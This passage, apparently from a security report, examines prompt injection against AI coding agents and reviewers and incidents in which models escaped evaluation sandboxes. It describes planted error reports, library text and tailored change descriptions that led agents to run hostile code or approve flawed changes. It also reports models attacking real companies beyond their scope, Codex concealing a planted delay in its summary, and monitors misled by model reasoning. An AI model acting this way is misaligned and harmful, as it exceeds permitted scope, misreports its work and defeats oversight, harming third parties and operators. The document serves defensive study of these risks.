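The attack worked, though accounts of its scale differ. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) says that more than 100 agents acted on the false reports in controlled tests, while SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says that assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. The Hacker News reports that Tenet tested at least 100 organisations with a success rate of 85%, which could mean that fewer than 100 were affected. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with keys that would have accepted a false report, but not all of them necessarily used vulnerable agents.

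The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the agents ran the attacker's code even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. Sentry called the problem "technically not defensible" and declined to fix its cause. It added a filter for one string of text, which an attacker can avoid by using different wording.

Tenet says that firewalls, access controls and endpoint security all miss the attack because every step in it is authorised. Tenet has an interest in this conclusion because it offers its own software for protecting agents, but it is probably right that a product looking for unauthorised actions would have found none. The developers had let their agents run any command with the developers' full privileges, which the principle of least privilege is meant to prevent. An agent confined to a sandbox without cloud keys might still have run Tenet's code, but the code could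 have stolen much less.

### How far criminals have got

Tenable and Tenet were demonstrating flaws, but the malware came from real attackers, some linked to governments. There is less evidence about ordinary criminals. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the email security company Proofpoint saw people on closed criminal forums developing and advertising tools for indirect prompt injection. Some sold them by subscription. The sales show that criminals expect the technique to be useful, but not that buyers have succeeded with it.

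In a study published in April 2026, Google looked for injected instructions on the public web. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the study used an archive that collects 2–3 billion pages a month. Google found malicious examples, including one that asked an AI system to email a computer's password file and login keys to the author, but it saw few advanced attacks. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's conclusion that attackers had not yet put published research to use on a large scale.

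The study left out social media and could not have covered private logs or email, where attackers targeting a particular company would be more likely to place their text. It measured what people had written, so it can't show how often AI systems followed the instructions. The evidence up to October 2026 establishes that real attackers are trying prompt injection against security tools, but there is much less evidence about whether they have benefited.

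### Comparing four controls

Imagining the same product with hand-written rules in place of the model helps to classify the main defences.

| Control | What it can do | Main weakness | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering incoming text | Stop crude or familiar instructions | Attackers can reword them | Dedicated |
| Labelling text by source | Make the model less likely to follow outside text | The model may ignore the label | Dedicated |
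| Restricting output | Block links and actions, whatever the model produces | A false summary can still get through | Adapted |
| Human confirmation | Let a person stop a harmful action | The person may rely on the model's account | Adapted |

Filtering out instructions is a control specific to AI tools, because a conventional log program would store a sentence such as "ignore your instructions" without being affected by it. Fetterman is optimistic about finding such text, since an attacker has to write it in plain language for the model to follow it. David C notes that there are endless ways to phrase an instruction. Both can be right, because the difficulty depends on the material. A message to an AI reviewer is out of place in a malicious script, and a scanner could remove comments before the model processes the code. An error report is supposed to contain advice in plain language, so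 a false report is much harder to detect. Filters can also block harmless text. When Google searched the web, many of the apparent prompt injections it found were examples in research papers and articles on the subject.

Conventional programs also often track which data came from outside, and they can refuse absolutely to run data marked as untrusted. A label inside a prompt only changes what the model is likely to do. David C says that marking outside text makes injection harder, so it is worth doing, but Tenet's results show that a warning may give little protection. Labels are more dependable when ordinary code uses them to withdraw the model's permissions, as in the rule from Willison and Bista.

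Restricting output is an adapted control. A conventional log viewer should also disable links from strangers, but its developer knows which fields strangers can write to and can leave links elsewhere on the page active. An attacker's text may influence any sentence in a language model's summary, so Google had to remove clickable links from all log summaries, including useful ones.

Organisations have long required a second person to approve changes to important systems, but when an AI agent proposes the change, that person also needs to see where the recommendation came from. A busy developer will probably approve a request that mentions only installing the recommended fix. The developer is much more likely to stop the attack if the request also shows that the recommendation came from an anonymous error report.

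## AI agents that review untrusted code

An AI agent that reviews outside code for security can be misled by that code, even when the person who ordered the review already suspects it. The developers in Tenet's tests, by contrast, had no particular reason to suspect their error reports. On 8 July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a US policy research organisation, published an attack on Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two coding agents that their makers also promote for defensive security work.

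### What AI Now tested and recommended

Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute tested Claude Code with three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and Codex with GPT-5.5. When they asked the agents for a security review of an open-source library, text they had planted in the library led both agents to run hostile code.

Both agents were running in a mode that lets them approve most of their own commands. A classifier checks each command, and the agent asks the user only about those the classifier flags as risky. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the attack works only in such a mode, and that users had to turn these modes on at the time.

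The researchers wrote the text for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. In some runs Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 noticed irregularities in the planted files, but the agent ran the code anyway. Milanov and Khlaaf say they repeated the attack successfully many times, but they give no success rate. They stopped once their code was running and did not try to reach other machines. The Hacker News knew of no criminal use.

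The AI Now Institute concluded that such agents are "not fit for purpose in safety-critical and national security domains", because the models can't reliably separate the data they examine from instructions. It advises organisations with safety-critical operations not to let an agent process untrusted data if any of the following is true:

- the agent can run arbitrary code
- it can reach security-critical systems, including the machine it runs on
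- its output feeds an automated process that does not clean its input, or informs security decisions.

It also advises against relying on people to approve each command when they are likely to be hurried or tired.

The first two conditions are strict versions of least privilege and isolation. The third goes much further. Security reviews exist to inform security decisions, so taken literally, it rules out AI review of outside code in these organisations, even inside a perfect sandbox. A single attack with no reported success rate is weak evidence for such a broad ban, because a reviewer that an attacker can sometimes fool may still find flaws that people miss. But the third condition addresses a risk that a sandbox can't remove.

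### How the companies responded

AI Now told both companies about the attack, although it fell outside their formal disclosure programmes. Neither had answered a request for comment when ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* appeared. A month after AI Now's publication, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the self-approving mode would become the default on several of its plans from 14 August. Anthropic did not mention AI Now, but it published two tests relevant to the dispute.

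In one test, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests, about 5% refused. The testers were not risking their own computers, so they may have taken less care, but Anthropic's real users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic and AI Now agree that people are poor at approving commands one by one, but Anthropic concludes that a classifier should approve them instead, and AI Now that the agent should not have the power to run them at all.

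In the other test, Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in the equivalent mode of Codex. AI Now had fooled Sonnet 5 in slightly earlier versions of Claude Code, so the result depends heavily on which attacks a tester tries.

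Zero successes also leave room for some risk. Ten attempts at the same scenario are likely to turn out alike, so it is safer to count 72 trials than 720. If 4% of all such scenarios worked, the chance of seeing no success in 72 would be

0.96⁷² ≈ 5%.

The true success rate could therefore be as high as about 4%. Trajectory's attacks had also been tuned to an older model, Opus 4.7, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues had shown that attackers do much better when they adapt to the specific defence.

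Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, did adapt his attack. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, he got Opus 5 in auto mode to run his code in 60–80% of attempts, depending on the variant. He made only five attempts with each of three variants, but even a much lower rate would be useful to an attacker. Anthropic told him that the product was working as designed and, in his paraphrase, that auto mode is a convenience feature and "not a security guarantee". PromptArmor, a security company, quotes a similar warning from OpenAI about OpenAI's own automatic approval.

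Given these warnings, the agent's owner has to provide the guarantee by other means. Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

### Whether the fault lies in the model

OpenAI had already concluded that a related attack did not create much new risk. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which its red team, staff who attack systems to find weaknesses, built a malicious software library that left instructions for Codex in a developer's project. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the developer's program and did not mention the delay in its summary of the changes.

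NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI in July 2025. OpenAI replied in August that the attack did not significantly increase the risk already posed by a compromised dependency (an outside library that a program needs to work), and that it planned no changes. NVIDIA called the reply "a fair assessment" because the library's code was already running in the environment where Codex worked.

OpenAI's interpretation of that attack supports using ordinary controls. A company that fixes the exact versions of its dependencies and scans them before use has a good chance of keeping the library out, which would leave Codex with no malicious instructions to follow. The agent did make the attack more persistent, though, because the delay was in the developer's own source code and would have remained after the library was removed.

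The same reasoning does not apply to AI Now's attack, because the hostile code did not run until the agent ran it during its review. A developer who had only read the library, or checked it with a conventional scanner that only reads files, would have been safe.

Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, blames the harness around the model, which controls what commands the model can run. He attacked agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using on their own public projects. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he says that prompt injection "was just the delivery mechanism". In one pattern he describes, a secret leaks through a series of decisions that each look reasonable. The harness approves a command because it only reads data, and a later step publishes the output.

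Anthropic patched each vulnerability that Meged reported, and he then found another route. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that Google and OpenAI made larger changes. Google changed which projects its agent trusts when it runs unsupervised, and OpenAI separated the stages of its workflow so that instructions planted in one would not pass to the next.

Meged's reading supports ordinary practice more than OpenAI's does. Engineers can repair a harness without changing the model, and checking permissions again at each step is an old principle. They do have to adapt that principle, because once a model has processed hostile text, an attacker may have influenced any command or sentence it produces. In *From Prompts to Pwns*, Lynch and Harang (2025) had told an audience of security professionals to assume that attackers may control an agent's model and to choose the agent's tools accordingly.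 Expert Insights' *NVIDIA Demonstrates AI Agent Exploits* quotes one of NVIDIA's researchers as saying that "LLM-powered software is still software."

But Meged was looking for leaked secrets and unauthorised actions. A good harness can prevent those, but no harness can verify a model's judgement that a piece of code is safe.

### One agent in four deployments

Suppose a company has an agent review an outside library before using it. The library's author misleads the agent into running the library's code and then reporting that the library is safe. How much the author gains from having the code run depends on where the agent ran it.

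In the safest deployment, the agent works on a temporary machine that holds only the library and no passwords or keys. Commands on the machine can't reach the network. If the model runs in a vendor's cloud, a separate program outside the machine can carry text to and from it. The attacker can waste some computing time and read a library he wrote himself, and then the company deletes the machine. To get further, he needs a second flaw that lets him break out of the isolation. This is possible, as AI Now points to two flaws in Claude Code's own sandbox, both published in 2026.

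If the same machine has network access, the attacker can download more tools and control it from outside. He can use it to attack other computers, whose owners will trace the attack to the company. If the machine is connected to the company's internal network, he can look for weak systems there. He can also send himself any private code that staff copied to the machine to see how the library works with it. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, which follows NVIDIA's guidance, lists blocking outbound connections first among its mandatory controls.

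On a developer's computer, the agent usually has all the developer's permissions. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) covers a different attack but lists what a hostile program can read there: login keys for other machines, cloud credentials, a history of typed commands and the source code of other projects. The attacker can act as the developer long after the review has ended, until someone notices and cancels the keys.

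The worst place to run an agent that reviews untrusted code is a build system, which assembles and releases a company's software automatically. The system may hold deployment keys, cloud credentials and the certificates that prove a release is genuine, and the agent runs there unsupervised. An attacker who obtains these secrets can publish malware as the company's own signed product. This can also harm customers who have never used an AI agent, much as CodeRabbit's exposed key put its customers' projects at risk. The company can avoid this by reviewing outside code in a separate job that holds no secrets.

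An attacker who gets the agent to run code gains almost nothing if the agent is on the isolated machine instead of the build system. Every control involved would give the same protection to a conventional program that runs untrusted code, such as RuboCop at CodeRabbit. As AI Now says, sandboxes have flaws. This is also true of the sandboxes in which analysts have long run malware, and the usual remedy is to add another barrier and leave nothing valuable inside.

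### Designs that limit a misled agent

Some agents can't do their job on an empty machine because they need private data or have to act on other systems. Meta's "Rule of Two", which the company published in October 2025, is a simple way of deciding how much power such an agent may have. It lists three properties:

- processing untrusted input
- having access to sensitive systems or private data
- changing things or communicating with the outside world.

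In its "Agents Rule of Two", Meta recommends that an agent do at most two of three things in any one session: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, Meta wants a person or another reliable check to supervise the agent.

An agent that reviews outside code always has the first property, and on a developer's computer it also has the other two, access to private data and access to the outside world. Removing either kind of access would satisfy the rule. The stated drawback is that an agent that needs all three properties can't work alone. Anthropic's experiment suggests a further drawback, because a supervisor who approves commands one at a time may miss most of the dangerous ones. The rule is also only a minimum, since an agent with no private data can still do harm if untrusted text leads it to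 delete something. The rule adapts the principle of least privilege by making what an agent may do depend on what it has read.

A more elaborate design, CaMeL, comes from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. Debenedetti and colleagues described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the work between two language models and a conventional program:

1. The first model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a short computer program.
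2. The second model reads the untrusted material and extracts what the plan asks for, but it has no tools.
3. The conventional program carries out the plan. It records where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before each action.

Suppose a user asks for an emailed list of the flaws in a library. The plan has the second model examine each file and then sends the results to her address. Text in a file can't add a step that runs a program, because the plan was complete before either model had seen the file. Ordinary code enforces this separation of instructions from data, which makes the design closer to a parameterised SQL query than a warning inside a prompt would be.

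CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. The owner also has to write and maintain its rules. CaMeL may reduce performance more in code review, because a good reviewer often decides what to examine next based on the last file, and a fixed plan leaves little room for that. Much of CaMeL comes from conventional computer security, but splitting the work between two models would be pointless in a tool that doesn't use models, so the design as a whole is a dedicated control.

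Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL does not stop untrusted text from distorting a summary. If text in a file causes the second model to report that the file contains no flaws, the plan still runs exactly as written and the user receives a false report.

### Limiting damage does not correct the verdict

A misled reviewer can cause two separate losses. Let p be the chance that the agent runs the attacker's code, and L the loss if it does. Let q be the chance that it wrongly approves a harmful library, and V the loss if the company then uses the library. The expected loss from one hostile library is

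pL + qV.

Isolation reduces L but doesn't affect q or V, because the company will run an approved library inside its own products, outside the sandbox. In the invented figures below, p and q are both 5%, and V is $400,000.

| Where the agent works | L | Expected loss from running the code | Expected loss from false approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated machine | $0 | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
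| Same machine with network access | $20,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 |
| Developer's computer | $400,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Build system with secrets | $4,000,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | $220,000 |

Moving the agent off the build system removes more than 90% of the expected loss, which is a strong argument for doing that first. The remaining $20,000 is the same in every row, and further isolation will not reduce it. For example, in NVIDIA's test, Codex worked in an isolated environment with internet access switched off and still produced a program with a hidden delay.

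A false approval makes the company worse off when people drop another check because they trust the agent, or when they would have rejected the library without its approval. If the company would have used the library without any review, the mistake changes nothing. The company can therefore reduce V by keeping its other checks and by limiting what the library can reach once it is in use. To reduce q, it has to make the agent harder to mislead.

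### Tests with misleading descriptions and comments

Several experiments in 2026 measured how easily an attacker can change an AI reviewer's verdict without making it run anything. In the most detailed, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026, *When AI Agrees Too Much*) first gave six models 247 files with known flaws and 250 repaired files, and varied what the prompt claimed about them. When the prompt firmly stated that the code had no such flaw, the share of flawed files that GPT-4o-mini flagged fell from 97.2% to 3.6%. The share fell from 97.4% to 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 95.7% to 88.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, though the drop for Opus was small enough to be chance.

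The high starting figures are misleading because the models flagged nearly everything. With a neutral prompt, Opus 4.5 also flagged 88% of the repaired files, although some of those contained other bugs. The researchers checked the explanations by hand and found that Opus 4.5 named the actual flaw in only 54% of its correct flags. Multiplying the share of flawed files flagged by the share of those flags with the right explanation shows that Opus 4.5 identified about 52% of the real flaws with the neutral prompt and 55% with the false assurance, compared with 41% and 44% for Sonnet 4.5. The assurance made these two models flag fewer files, but they did not find fewer of the real flaws. GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, identified only 8 of the 247 flaws.

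*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes a study by Shahriar and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion with eight models. Misleading context affected all eight, mainly by changing how readily they flagged code and less by changing how well they told flawed code from sound code. The change in flagging still matters if a project merges whatever its reviewer doesn't flag.

An attacker who submits a code change writes its description, though they normally can't write the reviewer's prompt. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore tested Claude Code and CodeRabbit, configured as real projects had configured them, in private copies of 20 projects. They reversed 33 old security fixes and submitted each reversal as a new change. When the descriptions were neutral, the reviewers rejected 29 of the 33 changes. A separate bug in CodeRabbit caused three of the four approvals.

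Stock claims about the code, such as that an expert had written it, did not help the attacker. In 264 tests they overturned one rejection, and none of five repeats reproduced that result. Sometimes they backfired because the reviewer noticed that the description contradicted the code. Cloudflare had seen something similar when it filled scripts with very large numbers of notices to AI reviewers.

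Arguments tailored to each change worked much better. The researchers had a language model write a description, submit it to the private copy, and revise it after each rejection, up to ten times. This got 32 of the 33 changes approved, including 28 of the 29 that had been rejected with neutral text. In one case, the reviewer gave full marks for security to a change that removed a check on users' permissions, after the description included a bogus mathematical proof that the check was unnecessary. When the researchers repeated the reviews, the approvals held 76% of the time for Claude Code and 66% for CodeRabbit. Each attempt cost less than $2 on average.

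The attacker in this experiment could rehearse as often as he liked. That is realistic for open-source projects, which usually publish their reviewing set-up, but less so for a company that keeps its set-up private. The experiment also tested only the AI reviewer, and a human reviewer or an automated test might have stopped some of the changes. Anthropic has since released several newer models, and the attack may work less well on them.

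*Trusting the Tool* reports that Thornton found no significant effect of hostile comments on leading models in a benchmark of 100 samples. This is good evidence against a collapse like GPT-4o-mini's, but weaker evidence against a moderate effect. If comments cut detection from 90% to 80%, a test with 100 samples in each condition would miss the difference about half the time. Results may also depend on how hard the attacker tries, as they did in the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues.

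*ALIBI* (2026) tested persistent attackers who could change only the comments, with up to five revisions of each. It counted only flaws that a detector had found in the uncommented code. According to *Trusting the Tool*, false claims of safety, including invented reports from analysis programs, got flaws past the detectors. A language model wrote the flawed code for these tests. Code written by models tends to have peculiarities of its own, so *ALIBI*'s results may not carry over exactly to code written by people. For the same reason, *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026), a test of misleading descriptions, takes its flaws from the history of real projects.

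Both *ALIBI* and Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the best defence was to keep the attacker's words away from the reviewer. In *ALIBI*, separating code from comments worked better than telling the model to distrust them. When Alexopoulos and colleagues removed only the description, many of the attacks on CodeRabbit still worked. When they also removed the commit message (the short note stored with a change) and the comments, the reviewers caught every change that the attack had got past them. Removing this text is a dedicated control, like other filtering of a model's input, but it also removes honest explanations, which may lead to more false alarms. A project could run the review both with and without the text, and have a person check the change whenever the verdicts differ.

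The only change that never passed review contained a call to `eval`, a command that runs text as code. CodeRabbit flagged it in every round, whatever the description said. A hand-written rule against `eval` would be just as hard to get around by changing the description, but it would also flag harmless uses and miss any flaw that no rule covered.

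## Security-testing agents that reached real organisations

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during security tests. The models had been told to attack something, and they attacked the wrong targets. No attacker had manipulated them, whereas the attacks on AI code reviewers all needed someone to write misleading text.

### What happened in the tests

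Anthropic tests how well its models can attack computer systems, partly to decide which safeguards to release them with. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to find a secret, the flag, on another machine. Irregular, a security company, built some of them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that models in Irregular's test environments had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

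After OpenAI disclosed a similar problem, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that involved breaches of real organisations. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 outside systems ran it before the registry removed it about an hour later. In the sixth, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

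One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Its scanner exposed credentials to the package it was examining, and Mythos 5 used them to get further into the security company's systems. CodeRabbit had made the same mistake by running RuboCop where untrusted code could read the company's secrets.

In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts (records of a model's work) and found no other case as serious.

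Meta and Google had also used Irregular. In August Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security flaw after Irregular inadvertently gave it internet access. Google later admitted that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google did not regard this as misbehaviour by the model, because Gemini stopped each time it identified the systems as real. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the incidents Meta and Google disclosed to the same underlying issue as Anthropic's. The incidents that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced are therefore closer to one failure at a shared supplier than to three independent failures.

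### The missing controls

Anthropic told the model in its prompts that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company noticed until July.

The most basic missing control was a block on outbound traffic, like the filtering that protected some servers from the Log4j flaw. Somebody also had to check that the block worked. One attempt to reach an outside address from the test machine would have revealed the fault, whereas watching how the models behaved was a poor way to find it. Six harmful runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run carried the same risk, the chance of seeing at least one breach in a trial of 1,000 runs would have been

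1 − (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4%.

The tests also lacked an enforced list of permitted targets. Human penetration testers agree in writing with their client which systems they may attack. Anthropic says none of its prompts stated which systems were in scope. Irregular says the instructions in the scenario with the matching name included the target's addresses inside the test network. Both statements can be true, because giving a model its target's addresses does not rule out other targets. A firewall that allowed traffic only to those addresses would have made the wording of the prompts much less important.

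A target list needs rechecking over time, because even a thorough check can go out of date when someone registers a new domain. Irregular normally checks that an invented company name doesn't belong to a real company, but it overlooked this domain, which was not widely known.

Better monitoring could have shortened the incidents. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. The Office of Representative Casar pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident disclosed in July had gone undetected for roughly three months, and doubted that the company's own systems would ever have caught it.

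Irregular's explanation is that the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks, so existing monitoring tools flag the permitted ones as well. If a monitor had wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless runs, staff would have had to examine about 1,400 false alarms to find six real cases. A rule that flags any connection to an unapproved address largely avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on whether an attack looks legitimate.

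NIST's 2021 measures for critical software already included network segmentation, logging and continuous monitoring, and applying them here required no knowledge of language models.

### When the program inside looks for gaps

A conventional vulnerability scanner on the same machine would have scanned its assigned addresses and stopped. The open connection would still have been a fault, but probably a harmless one, just as CrowdStrike's missing 21st value was harmless until a rule required it. An agent that can't reach its target may try another route, and it has plenty of time to do so. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

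In OpenAI's July incident, models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw, which checking the settings would not have revealed. This is a harder problem than the one in Anthropic's incident, where models used a connection that people had left open.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow stricter rules. The tests should have no internet access by default, and the evaluator should verify this before each test. A monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that leaves its permitted scope.

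Evaluators should also have the model itself try to escape from the sandbox before the real test, under close supervision and without internet access. Companies have long paid people to attack their own defences, but whoever tests a sandbox needs to be at least as good at finding gaps as the agent it will hold, and a new model may be better than the last tester.

Anthropic also has a rule that evaluators should confirm the exercise has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to go outside its limits. This rule would make little sense for a conventional scanner, which reports an error if it can't reach its target.

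Prompts should now state limits as instructions, such as not to access the internet, instead of claiming that there is no internet. This is sensible, but Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5 show that an instruction, unlike a firewall rule, can become less reliable as a run gets longer. Researchers replayed parts of the package incident and added a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier.

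Monitors that use language models have a related weakness, because the written reasoning of the model they check can mislead them. Anthropic ran one such monitor over the record of the package incident, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning described the internet as a simulation. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. AI code reviewers had likewise done better without the submitter's explanations. But removing the reasoning does not always help. In the research model's incident, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not written about the harm it was causing.

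| Control for a security-testing agent | What it can do | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking outbound traffic except to permitted targets | Stop the agent from reaching anyone else's systems | Ordinary |
| Checking the block before every run | Reveal a connection left open by mistake | Ordinary |
| Having the model try to escape first | Find gaps that a human tester or a settings check may miss | Adapted |
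| Stating permitted targets in the prompt | Make the agent less likely to leave its scope | Adapted |
| Monitoring the network for unapproved connections | Let staff stop a run early | Ordinary |
| Monitoring the model's written reasoning | Reveal some harmful plans, though the reasoning may mislead the monitor | Dedicated |

### How far the incidents apply to products

All of these incidents happened in evaluations of models, not in penetration-testing products that customers had bought. The models ran without the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block users of its public models from hacking. Anthropic later found that the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, likewise notes that commercial models typically have more guardrails.

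Anthropic's classifiers objected to the test transcripts almost immediately, but this is less reassuring for a product designed to attack systems. They probably objected because the instructions described an offensive exercise, and they would object to much legitimate penetration testing for the same reason. A more permissive filter can let real attacks through. Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's attack looked like a normal capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode is instructed not to block.

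For defensive work, Anthropic already gives some early-access partners models with reduced safeguards, and it says it is preparing separate practices for partners that use Mythos 5, which has no cyber safeguards. A penetration-testing product built on such a model would depend on its network controls almost as heavily as Irregular's tests did.

A security-testing product can't be disconnected from the network, because it has to reach the customer's systems. Those systems are often connected to suppliers' systems, which the customer can't authorise anyone to attack. Opus 4.7 assumed that a real company was a permitted target because it could reach the company and the name matched. An agent in a customer's network could make the same assumption about a supplier, so an enforced target list is even more important in a product than in a sealed test.

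Products do avoid one cause of the evaluation incidents. The agent can truthfully be told in its prompt that every system is real, so it has less reason to treat a stranger's database as part of a game.

### A configuration error, or too low a standard

There is a strong case for calling this a plain configuration error. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Malware analysts routinely confine worms in their laboratories because they assume the worms will spread if they can. Irregular and Anthropic could have taken the same precaution with a model instructed to hack.

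The test environments apparently weren't protected like core infrastructure, because they contained only fictional companies and seemed to pose little risk. Anthropic had reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, but it says the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. The incidents therefore show what can happen without such protection, but they aren't evidence that it would have failed.

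Others conclude that the usual standard of care is too low. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta calling misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asking for federal testing and containment standards. Misconfigurations are common even at competent companies. When Anthropic reviewed its recent evaluations, it found several more that its models had used, although none had led to a breach outside the sandbox. Tolerating occasional mistakes may be adequate for software that doesn't act on them, but not for an agent that may run thousands of times and explore its surroundings each time.

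The models' behaviour adds to this concern. In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, and that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. When researchers showed Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the package incident separately, it judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, it had clearly identified the systems as real in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now describes this as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. This analysis is Anthropic's own. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate.

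Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise, but not well enough for an owner to rely on their judgement. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour.

The National Law Review reports that NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary practices in October 2026 that build on ordinary incident response but define a separate type of incident for significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take.

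The configuration error explains the breaches at Irregular better than any new weakness alone. That doesn't justify keeping the old level of checking, because the same error would have done far less harm if the machine had been running a conventional scanner instead of an AI agent. Irregular thinks better use of existing safeguards could prevent most such incidents now, but perhaps not as models become stronger.

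How soon that happens depends on how often agents can defeat correctly configured isolation. In its recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems. OpenAI's incident shows that a model can do this, so anyone running a testing agent needs a second barrier outside the sandbox and a monitor that the agent can't switch off.

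## How NIST separates ordinary controls from AI-specific ones

After each incident, investigators had to work out which control was missing and whether it had anything to do with AI. Since 2025 NIST has been doing similar sorting in advance, one control at a time. It is preparing control overlays, which will explain how to apply existing security controls to AI systems, and the Cyber AI Profile, which will help organisations decide which security goals to pursue first. By the start of December 2026 NIST had published only early drafts of both.

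### The catalogue and its overlays

NIST keeps its security controls in a catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, which US federal agencies must use and many companies adopt voluntarily. Each control has a code, a requirement, and a discussion of how to meet it. Some requirements have blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often it must scan its systems for weaknesses under RA-05. Many controls have enhancements, which are optional additions with a second number in brackets, such as SC-07(10).

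No system needs the whole catalogue, so NIST publishes baselines, starting sets of controls for systems whose failure would cause low, moderate or high harm. An overlay adjusts a baseline for a particular technology or setting. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), an overlay can add, change or remove controls and set values that the controls leave open. Industrial equipment and high-performance computers already have overlays, so an AI overlay doesn't imply that ordinary security has failed.

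Victoria Pillitteri, who manages the NIST group responsible for the overlays, wrote in NIST's *Cybersecurity and AI* that AI systems in many respects need the same controls as any other software, and that NIST saw no reason to repeat them. The overlays would cover only controls that need a different implementation and address risks specific to AI. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* reported that she said "It's not a rip and replace" at a conference in May 2026.

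This is close to Dempsey's position on the burden of proof, but NIST also looks for the exceptions itself. Its staff choose a use for AI, assess the risks, select and tailor controls, and then compare them with the controls an organisation already has. That comparison would show most directly what ordinary practice lacks, but as of January 2026 NIST had not yet done it for any kind of AI.

### Three controls for predictive AI

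NIST (2026) has published the text of only one overlay, an annotated outline for predictive AI, meaning models that produce a score or a category. Malware classifiers are predictive models, though NIST's two examples are a model that predicts when machinery will need maintenance and one that screens job applicants' CVs. The outline discusses 11 controls and lists 48 more that NIST may add.

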